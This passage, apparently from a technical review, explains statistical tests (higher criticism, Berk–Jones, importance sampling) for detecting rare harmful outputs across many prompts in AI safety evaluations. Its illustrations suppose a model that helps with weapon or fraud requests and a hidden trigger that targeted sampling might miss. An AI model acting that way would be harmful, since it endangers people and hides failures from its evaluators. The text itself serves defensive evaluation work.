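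Trying every cut-off slightly raises the excess needed for detection, because the largest of many results tends to be higher by chance than any one of them. For an ordinary model, the largest excess grows like √(2 log log m), which is 2.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.5 for ten billion. Above the detection boundary, the excess at the best cut-off grows like a power of m, so it eventually becomes larger. Donoho and Jin use this to prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, just like a likelihood ratio test with the correct ε and μ. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) sets out the sparse and dense boundaries side by side and reviews a later result that extends this optimality to the dense case. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know in advance which case applies.

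### Knowing that bad prompts exist without knowing which

A high HC value does not identify the bad prompts. In the example, 21 prompts have p-values at or below 0.001. About ten of them are there by chance, and their scores do not distinguish them from the rest.

The evaluator needs a stronger signal to pick out the bad prompts than to detect that some are present. A cut-off equal to the shift catches half of the bad prompts, or on the order of m^(1 − β), along with about m^(1 − r) ordinary ones. The bad prompts outnumber the ordinary ones in this group only if r is greater than β. For 40 bad prompts in 10,000, that requires a shift of about 3.3. At a shift of 1.36, a cut-off set this way would catch 20 bad prompts and more than 860 ordinary ones.

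Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are ordinary, are designed for the stronger signals. In the standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the evaluator finds the largest i for which m·tᵢ/i is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent, and flags the i prompts with the smallest p-values. In the example, this ratio is 10/21 at a cut-off of 0.001 and 1/5 at 0.0001. Both exceed 5 percent, so the evaluator would flag nothing at either cut-off. Donoho and Jin prove that, as a test for whether any bad prompts exist, the procedure has the same detection boundary as a test based on the largest score. It is demanding because it must produce a list made up mostly of bad prompts, which is impossible when signals are rare and weak.

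A developer who has a list of bad prompts can examine and fix them. A significant HC value without a list is a reason to delay release or collect more data, and it makes sense to rerun the prompts with the smallest p-values. Fresh runs of the 21 prompts in the example would soon separate most of the bad ones from the ordinary ones.

### How the tests compare in practice

Adding up the evidence from all prompts works badly when few of them are bad. Fisher's method, a classical test, combines p-values by adding their logarithms, and Donoho and Jin prove that it fails for every β above ½ if r is at most 1. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar effect in a test that combines all the queries to an AI agent to decide whether the agent's behaviour has changed. When 1 query in 20 had shifted, the test raised the alarm no more often than its nominal false-alarm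 rate. When the experimenters instead held the total amount of change constant, the power stayed between 0.70 and 0.80, whether the change was in one query or in all 20. A test of this kind responds to the total, so noise from the other queries hides a weak change in a few.

The closest rival to higher criticism is the Berk–Jones test, which dates from 1979. It uses the same sorted p-values and the same cut-offs, but it measures each excess by a likelihood ratio:

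BJ = max m · [ (i/m) · log((i/m)/tᵢ) + (1 − i/m) · log((1 − i/m)/(1 − tᵢ)) ], over those i with tᵢ below i/m

For a moderate excess in a large count, this is close to half the square of the corresponding term in higher criticism. Donoho and Jin prove that the two tests have the same detection boundary. They differ when the expected count is small, because higher criticism divides by a standard deviation as if the count were normally distributed, which is a bad approximation for a count expected to be 1 or less.

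A single ordinary prompt can make HC large by chance. With 10,000 ordinary prompts, there is a 1 percent chance that the smallest p-value is below one in a million, which makes the first term of HC at least 9.9. To keep false alarms to 1 percent, the evaluator therefore needs a critical value of about 10, and an excess of six standard deviations in the middle of the range would go unreported. The Berk–Jones test avoids most of this problem because its likelihood ratio treats small counts correctly.

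*Higher criticism* (Li and Siegmund, 2014) calculates the power of both tests for 1,000 scores and a false-alarm probability of 1 percent, using a version of Berk–Jones adapted to small p-values. The first two rows of the table are calculated directly from the normal distribution for the same cases.

| Test | 2% of scores shifted by 2.5 | 0.5% of scores shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.24 | 0.05 |
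| Largest score | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Higher criticism | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Modified Berk–Jones | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Every test except the average performs well when about five scores are strongly shifted, but Berk–Jones is clearly the best when about 20 scores are shifted more weakly. Li and Siegmund found that most of the power of higher criticism came from the smallest p-value, which explains why higher criticism does little better than using the largest score alone.

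*The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Walther, 2011) reports the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 and a million scores. Berk–Jones had more power when β was below about 0.75, and higher criticism had more when β was above it. Walther's own test averages the likelihood ratios over all cut-offs instead of taking the largest, and gives half of the total weight to the smallest p-value. In the simulations, it performed about as well as the better of the other two at each β. It is a good choice for an evaluator who has no idea how many prompts are bad, but Berk–Jones is also a good choice if 10 to 100 bad prompts in 10,000 seem most likely.

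Donoho and Jin proposed a simpler repair, leaving out p-values below 1/m. This version, HC⁺, has a critical value of about 4 instead of 10 at a false-alarm probability of 1 percent. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows that narrowing the range further reduces power only slightly for moderately rare signals, but that a range without the smallest p-values fails completely for the rarest ones. An evaluator with 10,000 prompts who looks only at cut-offs of 0.01 and above expects at least 100 ordinary prompts beyond each one, with a standard deviation of about 10. Five bad prompts would add at most half a standard deviation to the count, however extreme their scores.

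### How slowly the theory takes hold

At the boundary, an evaluator with 10,000 prompts has little chance of detecting the bad ones. With 40 bad prompts and a shift of 1.36, the excess at the best cut-off is about 0.6 standard deviations, only slightly more than the average moves. The Hellinger bound used earlier for harmful rates applies here too, and implies that no test of these scores, even one that uses the correct ε and μ, can bring the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities below about 56 percent. The shift must reach roughly 2.5 before the typical excess passes the critical value of HC⁺.

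Detection improves only slowly as evaluations get larger. Donoho and Jin give the expected excess for r = 0.05 and β = ½, which is above the detection boundary, so detection is certain in the limit. The expected excess is 1.6 standard deviations for a million scores and 2.3 for ten billion, still below the 2.5 expected from chance alone. Higher criticism works well with a feasible number of scores when r and β are more favourable. In their simulation of a million scores, of which 1,000 had a shift of 2.04, the higher criticism values with and without the shifted scores were well separated.

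Walther concluded that the asymptotic theory is uninformative for samples of up to at least a million. Higher criticism and Berk–Jones are both optimal in theory, yet the difference in power between them was larger than the gain from using 100 times as many scores. The detection boundary is therefore useful for understanding which features of the data provide the evidence, but a poor guide to how many prompts an evaluation needs. To choose that number, an evaluator should simulate the planned test with plausible values of ε and μ.

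Running each prompt more times can help detect bad prompts more than adding prompts does, even though repeats may add little to an estimate of the overall rate. The shift μ grows with the square root of the number of repeats, k, because averaging reduces the noise in each score. Suppose the evaluator keeps the total number of runs fixed, but uses 2,500 prompts instead of 10,000 and runs each four times as often. About 10 bad prompts remain, and a shift of 1.36 becomes 2.72. The average still moves by 0.54 standard errors, so a test of the average does no better. But the largest expected excess rises from about 0.6 to about 2.6 standard deviations. The evaluator can't keep reducing the number of prompts, because a small enough set may contain no bad ones.

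### Setting the critical value

Asymptotic formulas for the critical value of HC are also unreliable. Walther tested the usual formula at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent and found actual rates of 19 percent with 10,000 scores and 18 percent with a million. The corresponding formula for Berk–Jones gave 6.4 and 6.2 percent.

Simulation avoids the problem. The evaluator draws m random p-values, calculates HC, repeats this many times and sets the critical value so that only 5 percent of the results exceed it. In 100,000 simulations, Donoho and Jin obtained critical values for HC⁺ of 3.17 with 1,000 scores and 3.30 with 125,000, so a short table is enough for most evaluations. Li and Siegmund derived a formula that agrees closely with simulation and is quicker to use for very small false-alarm probabilities.

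Such simulations assume that ordinary scores are independent and standard normal. This assumption matters more here than for a test of the average, because the evidence lies in the tail of the distribution, where small departures from normality can change the counts severalfold. In an example from Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, higher criticism gave a score of 6.1 for the difference between two types of leukaemia, based on measurements of 3,571 genes. Simulated normal scores put the p-value at about 5 in 100,000. When they shuffled the patients' data at random and recalculated the score 1,000 times, the p-value was about 1 in 100. The difference between the groups was still significant, but the p-value was some 200 times larger than under the normal model.

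An evaluator comparing two models could use the same technique by shuffling the outputs between the models within each prompt. If the models behave alike, each shuffled data set is as likely as the real one, so the evaluator doesn't need a formula for the score distribution. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) covers the case where the evaluator has no reference data. Its tests work even when the distribution is unknown, as long as ordinary scores are symmetric around zero.

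Correlated scores can also mislead the test, because near-copies of a prompt can produce clusters of small p-values without any bad behaviour. According to Donoho and Jin's review, ordinary higher criticism can perform poorly when correlation is strong. A modified version first transforms the scores to account for the correlations, but the correlations must be known or estimated accurately. Removing near-duplicates before the test is simpler.

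### Signals of unequal strength and other distributions

Real failures will not all shift the score by the same amount, and judges' grades need not be normally distributed. Cai and Wu derived a boundary that covers both complications. Consider a score so high that only a fraction m^(−s) of ordinary prompts reach it, and suppose that such a score is m^γ(s) times as likely for a bad prompt as for an ordinary one. Under mild conditions, the rarest detectable signals are those with

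β = ½ + max [ γ(s) − s + ½ · min(s, 1) ], over all s

or β = ½ if the maximum is negative. The formula repeats the earlier count in a general form. Beyond the cut-off, the number of bad prompts is m^(1 − β + γ(s) − s), and the chance variation in the number of ordinary ones is m^((1 − s)/2) until they run out at s = 1. Cai and Wu also prove that higher criticism reaches this more general boundary for normally distributed ordinary scores, without information about the bad prompts.

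If the shifts vary from prompt to prompt but have a maximum in units of √(2 log m), only that maximum affects the boundary. As m grows, a model whose bad prompts range from mild to severe becomes as detectable as one whose bad prompts are all severe. In a finite evaluation, this must be too optimistic when severe prompts are a tiny share of the bad ones. Variation can make bad prompts detectable even when their average shift is zero. If their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the formula gives β = ¾, or about 10 bad prompts in 10,000.

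Higher criticism also has less advantage over simpler tests when signal strength varies. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) considers signals whose strengths follow a normal distribution or one with heavier tails. A few of the bad prompts will then have very high scores, and an evaluator needs only one of them. In all the paper's simulated settings with β above ½, the largest-score test had about the same power as higher criticism. Higher criticism has the greatest advantage when the failures are all about equally mild.

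Heavy tails in the ordinary scores have the opposite effect. If judges occasionally give harmless outputs very high grades, the largest score is weak evidence of bad prompts. Donoho and Jin derived the detection boundary for the double exponential distribution, whose tails shrink like e^(−x) instead of e^(−x²/2). With 40 bad prompts in 10,000, higher criticism then needs a shift of about 1.8 units in the limit, and the largest-score test about 5.5. The best cut-off is at the shift itself rather than at twice the shift, because raising it further no longer removes ordinary prompts faster than bad ones.

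Evaluations often have more runs for some prompts than for others. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) shows that plain higher criticism (HC) is no longer optimal in this case. The same misbehaviour produces a larger shift on a prompt with 200 runs than on one with five, so the poorly sampled prompts mostly add noise. Chan calculates HC using only prompts with at least k runs, repeats this for different values of k, and takes the largest result. Because trying every k takes a lot of computation, Chan suggests using a few representative values. Unless the evaluator repeats the whole search in each simulation that sets the critical value, false alarms will be too frequent.

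An evaluator might also record several scores per prompt, such as harmfulness, deception and refusal. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) extends Cai and Wu's boundary to such data, but leaves it unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to reach that boundary. With several scores, there is no single natural order from ordinary to extreme, so there is no obvious p-value. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) studies another way to pool p-values, transforming them so that the smallest dominate the total. In simulations with 50,000 scores, this method was at best marginally more powerful than the largest-score test, and its detection boundary is unknown.

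Medical statisticians already apply higher criticism to real data. *lifelines-hc* (2026), a software package for comparing survival between two groups of patients, calculates a p-value for each time interval and combines them with higher criticism. In each of four medical datasets, this gave a p-value of 0.014 or less, while the standard log-rank test, which adds up the evidence over the whole period, gave 0.26 or more. The two tests can therefore disagree sharply, but these cases don't show how often higher criticism is right, because nobody knows for certain which of the differences are real.

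## How do these tests perform on yes-or-no results from an imperfect judge?

The tests for a few bad prompts assumed that a judge grades every output on a continuous scale. Many evaluations record only whether the judge flagged the output, and judges sometimes flag harmless ones. If a judge flags a share f of harmless outputs and a share s of harmful ones, the share of all outputs that it flags is

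(1 − p) · f + p · s

When harm is rare and the judge catches every harmful output, the fraction of outputs it flags is very nearly f + p, where f is the judge's false-positive rate and p is the rate of harmful outputs. The evaluator wants to know p but observes only the sum.

### What false flags cost

An evaluator who knows f exactly can count flags instead of harmful outputs and add f to both rates in the square-root formula:

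N ≈ 2.71 / (√(f + p1) − √(f + p0))²

For the developer's rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000, with both errors at 5 percent, this gives:

| False-flag rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Zero | 17,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87,400 |
| 1 in 100 | about 700,000 |

The cost rises faster for rarer harms. Suppose that the acceptable rate is zero and that p is far below f. Then √(f + p) − √f is about p / (2√f), and the formula becomes

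N ≈ 10.8 f / p²

To detect a harmful rate of 1 in 100,000 with a judge that wrongly flags 1 output in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 109 million runs. With a perfect judge, the evaluator would need 300,000, by the rule of three. In 109 million runs, the imperfect judge raises about 109,000 false flags, with a standard deviation of 330, and the harmful outputs add 1,090 more. Halving the harmful rate doubles the number of runs needed with a perfect judge and quadruples it with the imperfect one.

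Harmful outputs that the judge misses also require more extra runs when there are false flags. A judge that catches 80 percent of harmful outputs reduces the measured excess to 0.8p. The evaluator then needs 1.25 times as many runs if there are no false flags, but 1.56 times as many if there are many, because the number of runs then scales with the inverse square of the excess.

These figures assume that nobody checks the flags. In 300,000 runs, the judge would flag about 300 harmless outputs and three harmful ones, and people could read all of them. If the readers wrongly confirmed 1 false flag in 100, the false-flag rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

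### When the false-flag rate is uncertain

More runs cannot make up for not knowing f. A harmless model with a false-flag rate of 15 in 10,000 and a model with a false-flag rate of 10 in 10,000 and a harmful rate of 5 in 10,000 produce exactly the same distribution of flags at any N, so no test based on the flags can distinguish them.

Suppose people have checked 10,000 harmless outputs and the judge flagged 10 of them. The estimate of f is 10 in 10,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000. If the model produced harmful outputs at the developer's unacceptable rate of 5 in 10,000, the total flag rate would be about 15 in 10,000. That is inside the interval, so false flags alone could explain it, however many times the evaluator runs the model. Only checking more harmless outputs would help, and it would take about 38 million to reduce the uncertainty in f to plus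 or minus 1 in 100,000.

The checked outputs should also come from the tested model or one that writes very similarly, because a judge that reacts to a particular tone or to long answers may have a different false-flag rate for each model. Wan and colleagues compared automated judges and found that they disagreed widely about the same responses, so an evaluator can't assume that a rate measured for one judge applies to another.

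### An example with 10,000 prompts

An evaluator who counts flags separately for each prompt can sometimes detect a much smaller excess than one who uses only the total. Suppose an evaluation runs 10,000 prompts 50 times each, and the judge has a known false-flag rate of 0.2 percent on every prompt. An ordinary prompt then gets 0.1 false flags on average, and its count closely follows a Poisson distribution. The whole evaluation should produce about 1,000 false flags, with a standard deviation of 32.

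Now suppose that the model misbehaves on 20 of the prompts, and the judge flags 6 percent of the outputs on those. Each of the 20 collects 3 flags on average instead of 0.1. Together they add 58 flags, which raises the total by 1.8 standard errors. That is suggestive but not decisive. The prompts with several flags are much more informative:

| Flags on a prompt | p-value | Prompts expected by chance | With 20 prompts flagged at 6% | With 40 prompts flagged at 2% |
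|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.095 | 952 | 969 | 973 |
| 2 or more | 0.0047 | 47 | 63 | 57 |
| 3 or more | 0.00015 | 1.5 | 13 | 4.8 |
| 4 or more | 0.000004 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

With 20 prompts at 6 percent, about 13 prompts have three or more flags, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. The probability of getting 13 or more such prompts by chance is about 1 in 90 million.

The second column gives the p-value that higher criticism uses for each count. At three flags the excess is 9.3 standard deviations.

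With 40 prompts at 2 percent, each affected prompt averages only one flag, and the total rises by 1.1 standard errors. The excess is 0.7 standard deviations at one flag, 1.5 at two and 2.6 at three. Every test becomes much weaker, as the power table below shows. Each test has a false-alarm probability of at most about 5 percent.

| Test | 20 prompts at 6% | 40 prompts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of flags | 57% | 30% |
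| Number of prompts with 2 or more | 72% | 42% |
| Number of prompts with 3 or more | over 99% | 52% |
| Any prompt with 4 or more | over 99% | 55% |
| Higher criticism | over 99% | about 65% |

Higher criticism is the best of the five in the harder case because it combines evidence from several cut-offs, none of which is decisive. It offers no advantage in the easier case, where an evaluator who looked for a prompt with four flags would almost always find one and would also know which prompts to examine.

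### When higher criticism adds nothing

If the evaluator runs each prompt only once, a prompt has either one flag or none, so there are only two possible p-values and one useful cut-off. Higher criticism reduces to

(X − mf) / √(mf(1 − f))

where X is the total number of flags. This is the ordinary test of the overall rate. No cleverer statistic could do better. If the affected prompts are scattered at random, each result is an independent yes or no with the same slightly raised probability, and the total contains all the information about that probability.

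A perfect judge makes higher criticism unnecessary for a different reason. If the acceptable rate is zero, a single flag is enough to fail the model, so there is no need to test for an excess over chance. This only works if the judge is perfect, because even a false-flag rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about five flags in 500,000 runs of a harmless model.

### More prompts or more repeats?

These two cases lead to different designs. With a perfect judge, the evaluator wants the best chance of seeing at least one failure. Let a fraction ε of prompts be affected, and let each run on them fail with probability g. With N runs in total and k runs per prompt, the expected number of prompts that show a failure is

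(N/k) · ε · [1 − (1 − g)ᵏ]

This is largest at k = 1, because a second run is wasted if the prompt has already failed or is unaffected.

With a noisy judge, one flag is weak evidence of a problem, so the evaluator needs several on the same prompt. The next table gives the chance of detecting the problem with a suitable cut-off when affected prompts make up 0.2 percent of the distribution. The first column of results is for the judge in the example, who flags 0.2 percent of ordinary outputs and 6 percent of outputs on affected prompts, with 500,000 runs in total. The second is for a perfect judge and affected prompts that fail 6 percent of the time, with only 10,000 runs.

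| Runs per prompt | Noisy judge, 500,000 runs | Perfect judge, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99% | 32% |
| 500 | 86% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 0.4% |

When the judge is noisy, more runs per prompt improve detection up to a point. At 500 runs per prompt, every affected prompt in the sample is obvious, but the sample has only 1,000 prompts, and about one in seven samples of that size contains no affected prompts.

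A reasonable rule is to use more prompts when the judge is reliable and more repeats when it is noisy. With a noisy judge, k should be large enough that an affected prompt collects more flags than any ordinary prompt is likely to get by chance. The number of prompts should be at least 3/ε, which gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected prompt, and somewhat more if the cut-off misses some affected prompts.

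If the harm is concentrated, this design can avoid most of the extra runs that false flags require. Suppose again that the harmful rate is 1 in 100,000 and the false-flag rate is 1 in 1,000, and that all the harm comes from 1 prompt in 10,000, which produces harmful behaviour in a tenth of its runs. The evaluator runs 40,000 prompts 50 times each and fails the model if any prompt has four or more flags. A harmless model fails this test about 1 percent of the time and the harmful one about 95 percent. The test takes 2 million runs, compared with 109 million for a test of the total. But if every prompt produces harmful behaviour once in 100,000 runs, repeating prompts adds no information beyond the total, and the evaluator needs all 109 million runs. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies, so a clean result from the smaller test is evidence only against concentrated harm.

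### What the theory says about counts

The normal-score theory does not cover prompts with so few flags, but statisticians have worked out detection boundaries for counts. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2013) studied yes-or-no data because of a problem in genetics. In one heart study, researchers found 93 variants in three genes among 3,476 people, and about half appeared in only one person. A variant seen in one person is like a prompt with one run.

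In the simplest model of Mukherjee and colleagues, each of m groups has k yes-or-no results, and an ordinary group produces a yes half the time. They prove that if fewer than about √m groups are affected and k is much smaller than log m, every test fails in the limit, even if the affected groups produce a yes every time. This cannot happen with normally distributed scores, because a strong enough signal is always detectable.

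A rough count shows where the logarithm comes from. About m/2ᵏ ordinary groups produce k yeses out of k by luck, and that number varies by about its square root. The m^(1 − β) affected groups stand out only if they outnumber this variation, which requires

k > (2β − 1) · log₂ m

With 10,000 groups, this is about 3 repeats if 40 are affected and about 10 if only three are.

No evaluator would use a judge that flags half of all harmless outputs. If the judge instead flags a fraction f of them, the same count gives the condition k > (2β − 1) · log m / log(1/f). For 40 affected prompts and a false-flag rate of 0.2 percent, the right-hand side is 0.3, so one run per prompt is enough if the judge flags the affected prompts every time. The judge would raise about 20 false flags and 40 true ones. The theorem therefore shows the difficulty of using very noisy judges, and its threshold does not apply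 directly to good ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues also consider changes in both directions, which could happen if a new model behaves worse than its predecessor on some prompts and better on others. With one run per prompt, equal numbers of equally large changes in opposite directions cancel exactly, and no test can detect them however many prompts are affected. A second run makes detection possible if more than √m prompts have changed enough, because two runs on a changed prompt agree more often than chance predicts.

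If the number of repeats per group, k, is much larger than log m, where m is the number of groups, the detection boundary is the same as for normal scores, and a version of higher criticism reaches it. With 40 affected groups among 10,000 and 100 repeats per group, the smallest change detectable in the limit is from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

For rare flags, the more relevant model is that of Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*. Each prompt has a Poisson count with a known mean λ, which here is the expected number of false flags, kf. They find two regimes:

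- If λ is much larger than log m, the counts behave like normal scores and higher criticism is optimal.
- If λ is much smaller than log m, a test that uses only the smallest p-value succeeds whenever any test does. In the limit, an affected prompt needs a mean above λ^(1 − β) · (log m)^β.

With a false-flag rate of 0.2 percent, λ reaches 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000, only after about 4,600 runs per prompt, so most evaluations with a decent judge belong to the second regime. At 500 runs per prompt, λ is 1, and 40 affected prompts are detectable in the limit if they receive more than about 3.8 flags each.

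The limiting theory again predicts finite-sample performance poorly. Arias-Castro and Wang simulated 10,000 counts, in some cases with means as low as 1. Higher criticism was clearly the best test with about 40 affected counts, although the smallest p-value should be enough according to the theory for small means. With about six affected counts, the tests that use only the most extreme result did better. Smaller means made detection harder throughout.

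Their theory assumes that λ is at least 1, but λ is 0.1 in the example. Chan covers the case between the two regimes, in which λ is a fixed multiple of log m, and proves that higher criticism is optimal there too. For λ = 0.1 and 10,000 prompts, Chan's formulas give higher criticism an advantage over the largest count in the limit only if the judge flags affected prompts less than about six times as often as ordinary ones, or less than 1.2 percent of the time. In the example the judge flags them 30 or 10 times as often, which is why looking for a prompt with four flags worked so well. The formulas also imply that as few as seven affected prompts should be detectable at a ratio of 10, yet higher criticism detected 40 only about two times in three.

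### Ties, odd prompts and near-copies

Higher criticism assumes that p-values from an acceptable model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, about 9,050 of the 10,000 prompts have no flags and share a p-value of 1, and nearly all the others have a p-value of 0.095 or 0.0047. This makes the standard critical values too high. For HC⁺, the version that leaves out p-values below 1/m, the usual critical value is about 3.2. With 40 prompts at 2 percent, using that value lowers the power from about 65 percent to below 40 percent.

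Arias-Castro and Wang solve this by comparing the number of p-values at or below each cut-off t with the number expected under the Poisson distributions, instead of with m·t. They set the critical value by simulating counts from an ordinary model. Another solution is to break ties by adding a random element to each p-value, which makes the distribution exactly even. Statisticians often do this in proofs, but it adds noise and tends to reduce power in practice.

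A more serious problem is that a judge's mistakes are not spread evenly across prompts. A judge may always flag answers that quote a violent song lyric or explain how a vaccine is made from a virus. Suppose that 20 harmless prompts out of 10,000 draw a flag every time and the judge never errs on the rest. The average false-flag rate is 0.2 percent, as in the example. The total number of flags would look normal, but higher criticism would report an overwhelming excess, because 20 prompts would have 50 flags each. The test would correctly detect that some prompts differ from the others, but the difference would come from the judge's errors rather than from harmful behaviour.

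Donoho and Jin describe a similar problem in genetics, where measurements that should follow a known distribution when nothing is wrong often don't, because of unsuspected sources of variation. They follow a suggestion by the statistician Bradley Efron and rescale the scores using the data's own mean and standard deviation. This works for thousands of roughly normal scores but would not work for counts that are nearly all zero, so the evaluator needs separate information about each prompt.

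Near-copies of a prompt can distort the test's results here too, since a judge that misreads one paraphrase will probably misread the others. The evaluator can combine the near-copies into one prompt with more runs instead of removing them.

### Comparing with a trusted model

An evaluator can get separate information about each prompt by giving the same prompts to a reference model already known to be acceptable. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, developed a test for data of this kind. If both models have the same number of runs on a prompt and behave alike, each flag is equally likely to have come from either one. For each prompt, the evaluator takes the total number of flags and calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the split between the models would be if each flag were a fair coin toss. The evaluator then applies higher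 criticism to these p-values.

The judge's false-flag rate does not appear in this calculation. If a harmless prompt always draws a flag, each model gets 50 flags on it, and this even split is no evidence of a difference between the models.

The drawback is that the reference counts are noisy too. If counts are high, the detection boundary has the same shape as before, but the required strength r is twice as large. Since r grows in proportion to the number of repeats, the tested model needs twice as many runs per prompt, and the reference model needs that many too. Donoho and Kipnis point out that much of this loss disappears if one sample is far larger than the other, because the larger sample's rates are then almost known. A developer could therefore collect a very large set of reference runs once and reuse it for every later model.

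The loss is much greater when counts are low. Three flags for the tested model and none for the reference give a one-sided p-value of 1 in 8, whereas three flags gave 0.00015 when the evaluator knew f. With 20 affected prompts among 10,000, Donoho and Kipnis's boundary is about 3.9 extra flags per affected prompt. The example has 2.9, so their test would fail there even in the limit.

They suspected that their test could be improved for very low counts, and Chan confirmed that leaving out the prompts with few flags improves it. In the example, suppose the evaluator also runs the reference model 50 times per prompt. Only about four prompts would have five or more flags across the two models, and nearly all of those prompts would be affected ones. For about three of the four, every flag would come from the tested model, which happens by chance at most 1 time in 32. Three such results among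 four prompts would be strong evidence. Among all 10,000 prompts, the usual formula would predict 312 p-values that small, so three would not be evidence of an excess.

When the two samples differ in size, Donoho and Kipnis estimate each model's expected share of the flags from the total counts, because they want to ignore overall differences in volume. A safety evaluator should instead calculate that share from the known number of runs for each model. Otherwise, a model that was slightly worse on every prompt would look the same as the reference.

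A comparison also cannot reveal harm that both models produce equally often, and it works only if the judge treats the two models alike. If the tested model writes longer answers and the judge flags long answers more often, the comparison will show a difference even when the models are equally harmful.

Donoho and Kipnis list authorship attribution and public health surveillance as uses of their test, and Donoho and Jin's review describes several uses in genetics, including a study that measured the overall genetic signal for nine metabolic traits. The AI safety evaluations described so far did not use higher criticism. OpenAI, for example, reports GPT-5.4's results as percentages for whole categories of prompts, and outsiders can't apply the test to these because it requires the number of flags and runs for each prompt.

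## Can targeted sampling or extrapolation measure rates too small to observe?

A plain random sample of N runs can put an upper limit of about 3/N on the harmful rate, but it can't measure a rate far below 1/N, because it will almost always contain no harmful output. To measure such a rate, an evaluator can draw likely failures more often than they would naturally occur and correct for this afterwards, or measure something common enough to observe and extrapolate from it. Both methods depend on an assumption about failures that nobody has seen.

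### Drawing likely failures more often

The harmful rate p is the average of h(x), the chance that a run on prompt x turns out harmful, over the stated distribution D. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws prompts from a different distribution, Q, in which failures are more common. Each run then gets the weight D(x)/Q(x), which undoes the change:

p = Σ D(x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

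The estimate is the total weight of the harmful runs divided by N. On average it equals p if every prompt on which the model can fail has a nonzero probability under Q.

The model described at the start complies with a tenth of requests for help with a weapon. Those requests make up 1 in 1,000 of all requests, so the harmful rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 plain runs would produce no harm about 90 percent of the time. If the evaluator instead draws weapon requests half of the time, each has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 50 of the 500 weapon requests will produce harm, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14 percent of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 530,000 runs to be as precise.

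An ideal Q would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would then have weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. But building this distribution requires already knowing p, so practical methods only approximate it.

### How the estimate can be falsely low

Suppose the same model also helps every time with a kind of fraud the evaluator never thought of, and 4 requests in 10,000 ask for it. The true harmful rate is then 5 in 10,000, the developer's unacceptable rate. Only half of the draws come from traffic other than weapon requests, so about 1 run in 5,000 is a fraud request, and 82 percent of evaluations with 1,000 runs contain none. Those evaluations give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with a small standard error. Most of the others contain one fraud request, whose weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The average over many evaluations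 is correct, but a single evaluation will usually make the model look acceptable.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. The usual diagnostics don't reveal it, because they test whether a few runs carry most of the weight, which would make the estimate unstable. In the 82 percent of evaluations that miss the fraud requests, every harmful run has the same weight of 0.002, so the estimate looks stable.

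As a partial safeguard, the evaluator can take a fixed share λ of the N draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the λN plain draws put a rule-of-three bound on failures outside the targeted region. In the example, 500 plain draws without a failure give a bound of 60 in 10,000. Targeting therefore measures the suspected failures precisely, but it bounds all others no more tightly than plain sampling would. An estimate above the limit that rests on many harmful runs is strong evidence against a model. An estimate below the limit supports release only if there is good reason to think that Q covers the important failures, and a hidden trigger is an obvious example of one it might miss.

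### The origin in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this problem for language models and called it "low probability estimation". They used three small models, of one, two and four layers, and always took the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input was random. They drew the inputs from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. A model "failed" if its next token was one particular target.

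To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 targets with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would almost never produce a target.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, shifting the inputs towards tokens that make the target more likely. The other two don't search for failing inputs. The better of these works with the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real runs into n² artificial ones. Suppose a failure requires two conditions, each of which holds in 1 run in 30,000. A sample of 65,536 runs will probably contain each condition about twice,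 but never both together. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is about 1 in 900 million, and the evaluator can estimate it without having seen a failure.

Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. Wu and Hilton still want more research on methods that use activations, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs and may not be able to. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but we can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the hash as random.

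Their main score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high, although a score that treats the two errors equally gave similar results. The main score is also undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns if it finds no failing input, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have the true rates in practice. They designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

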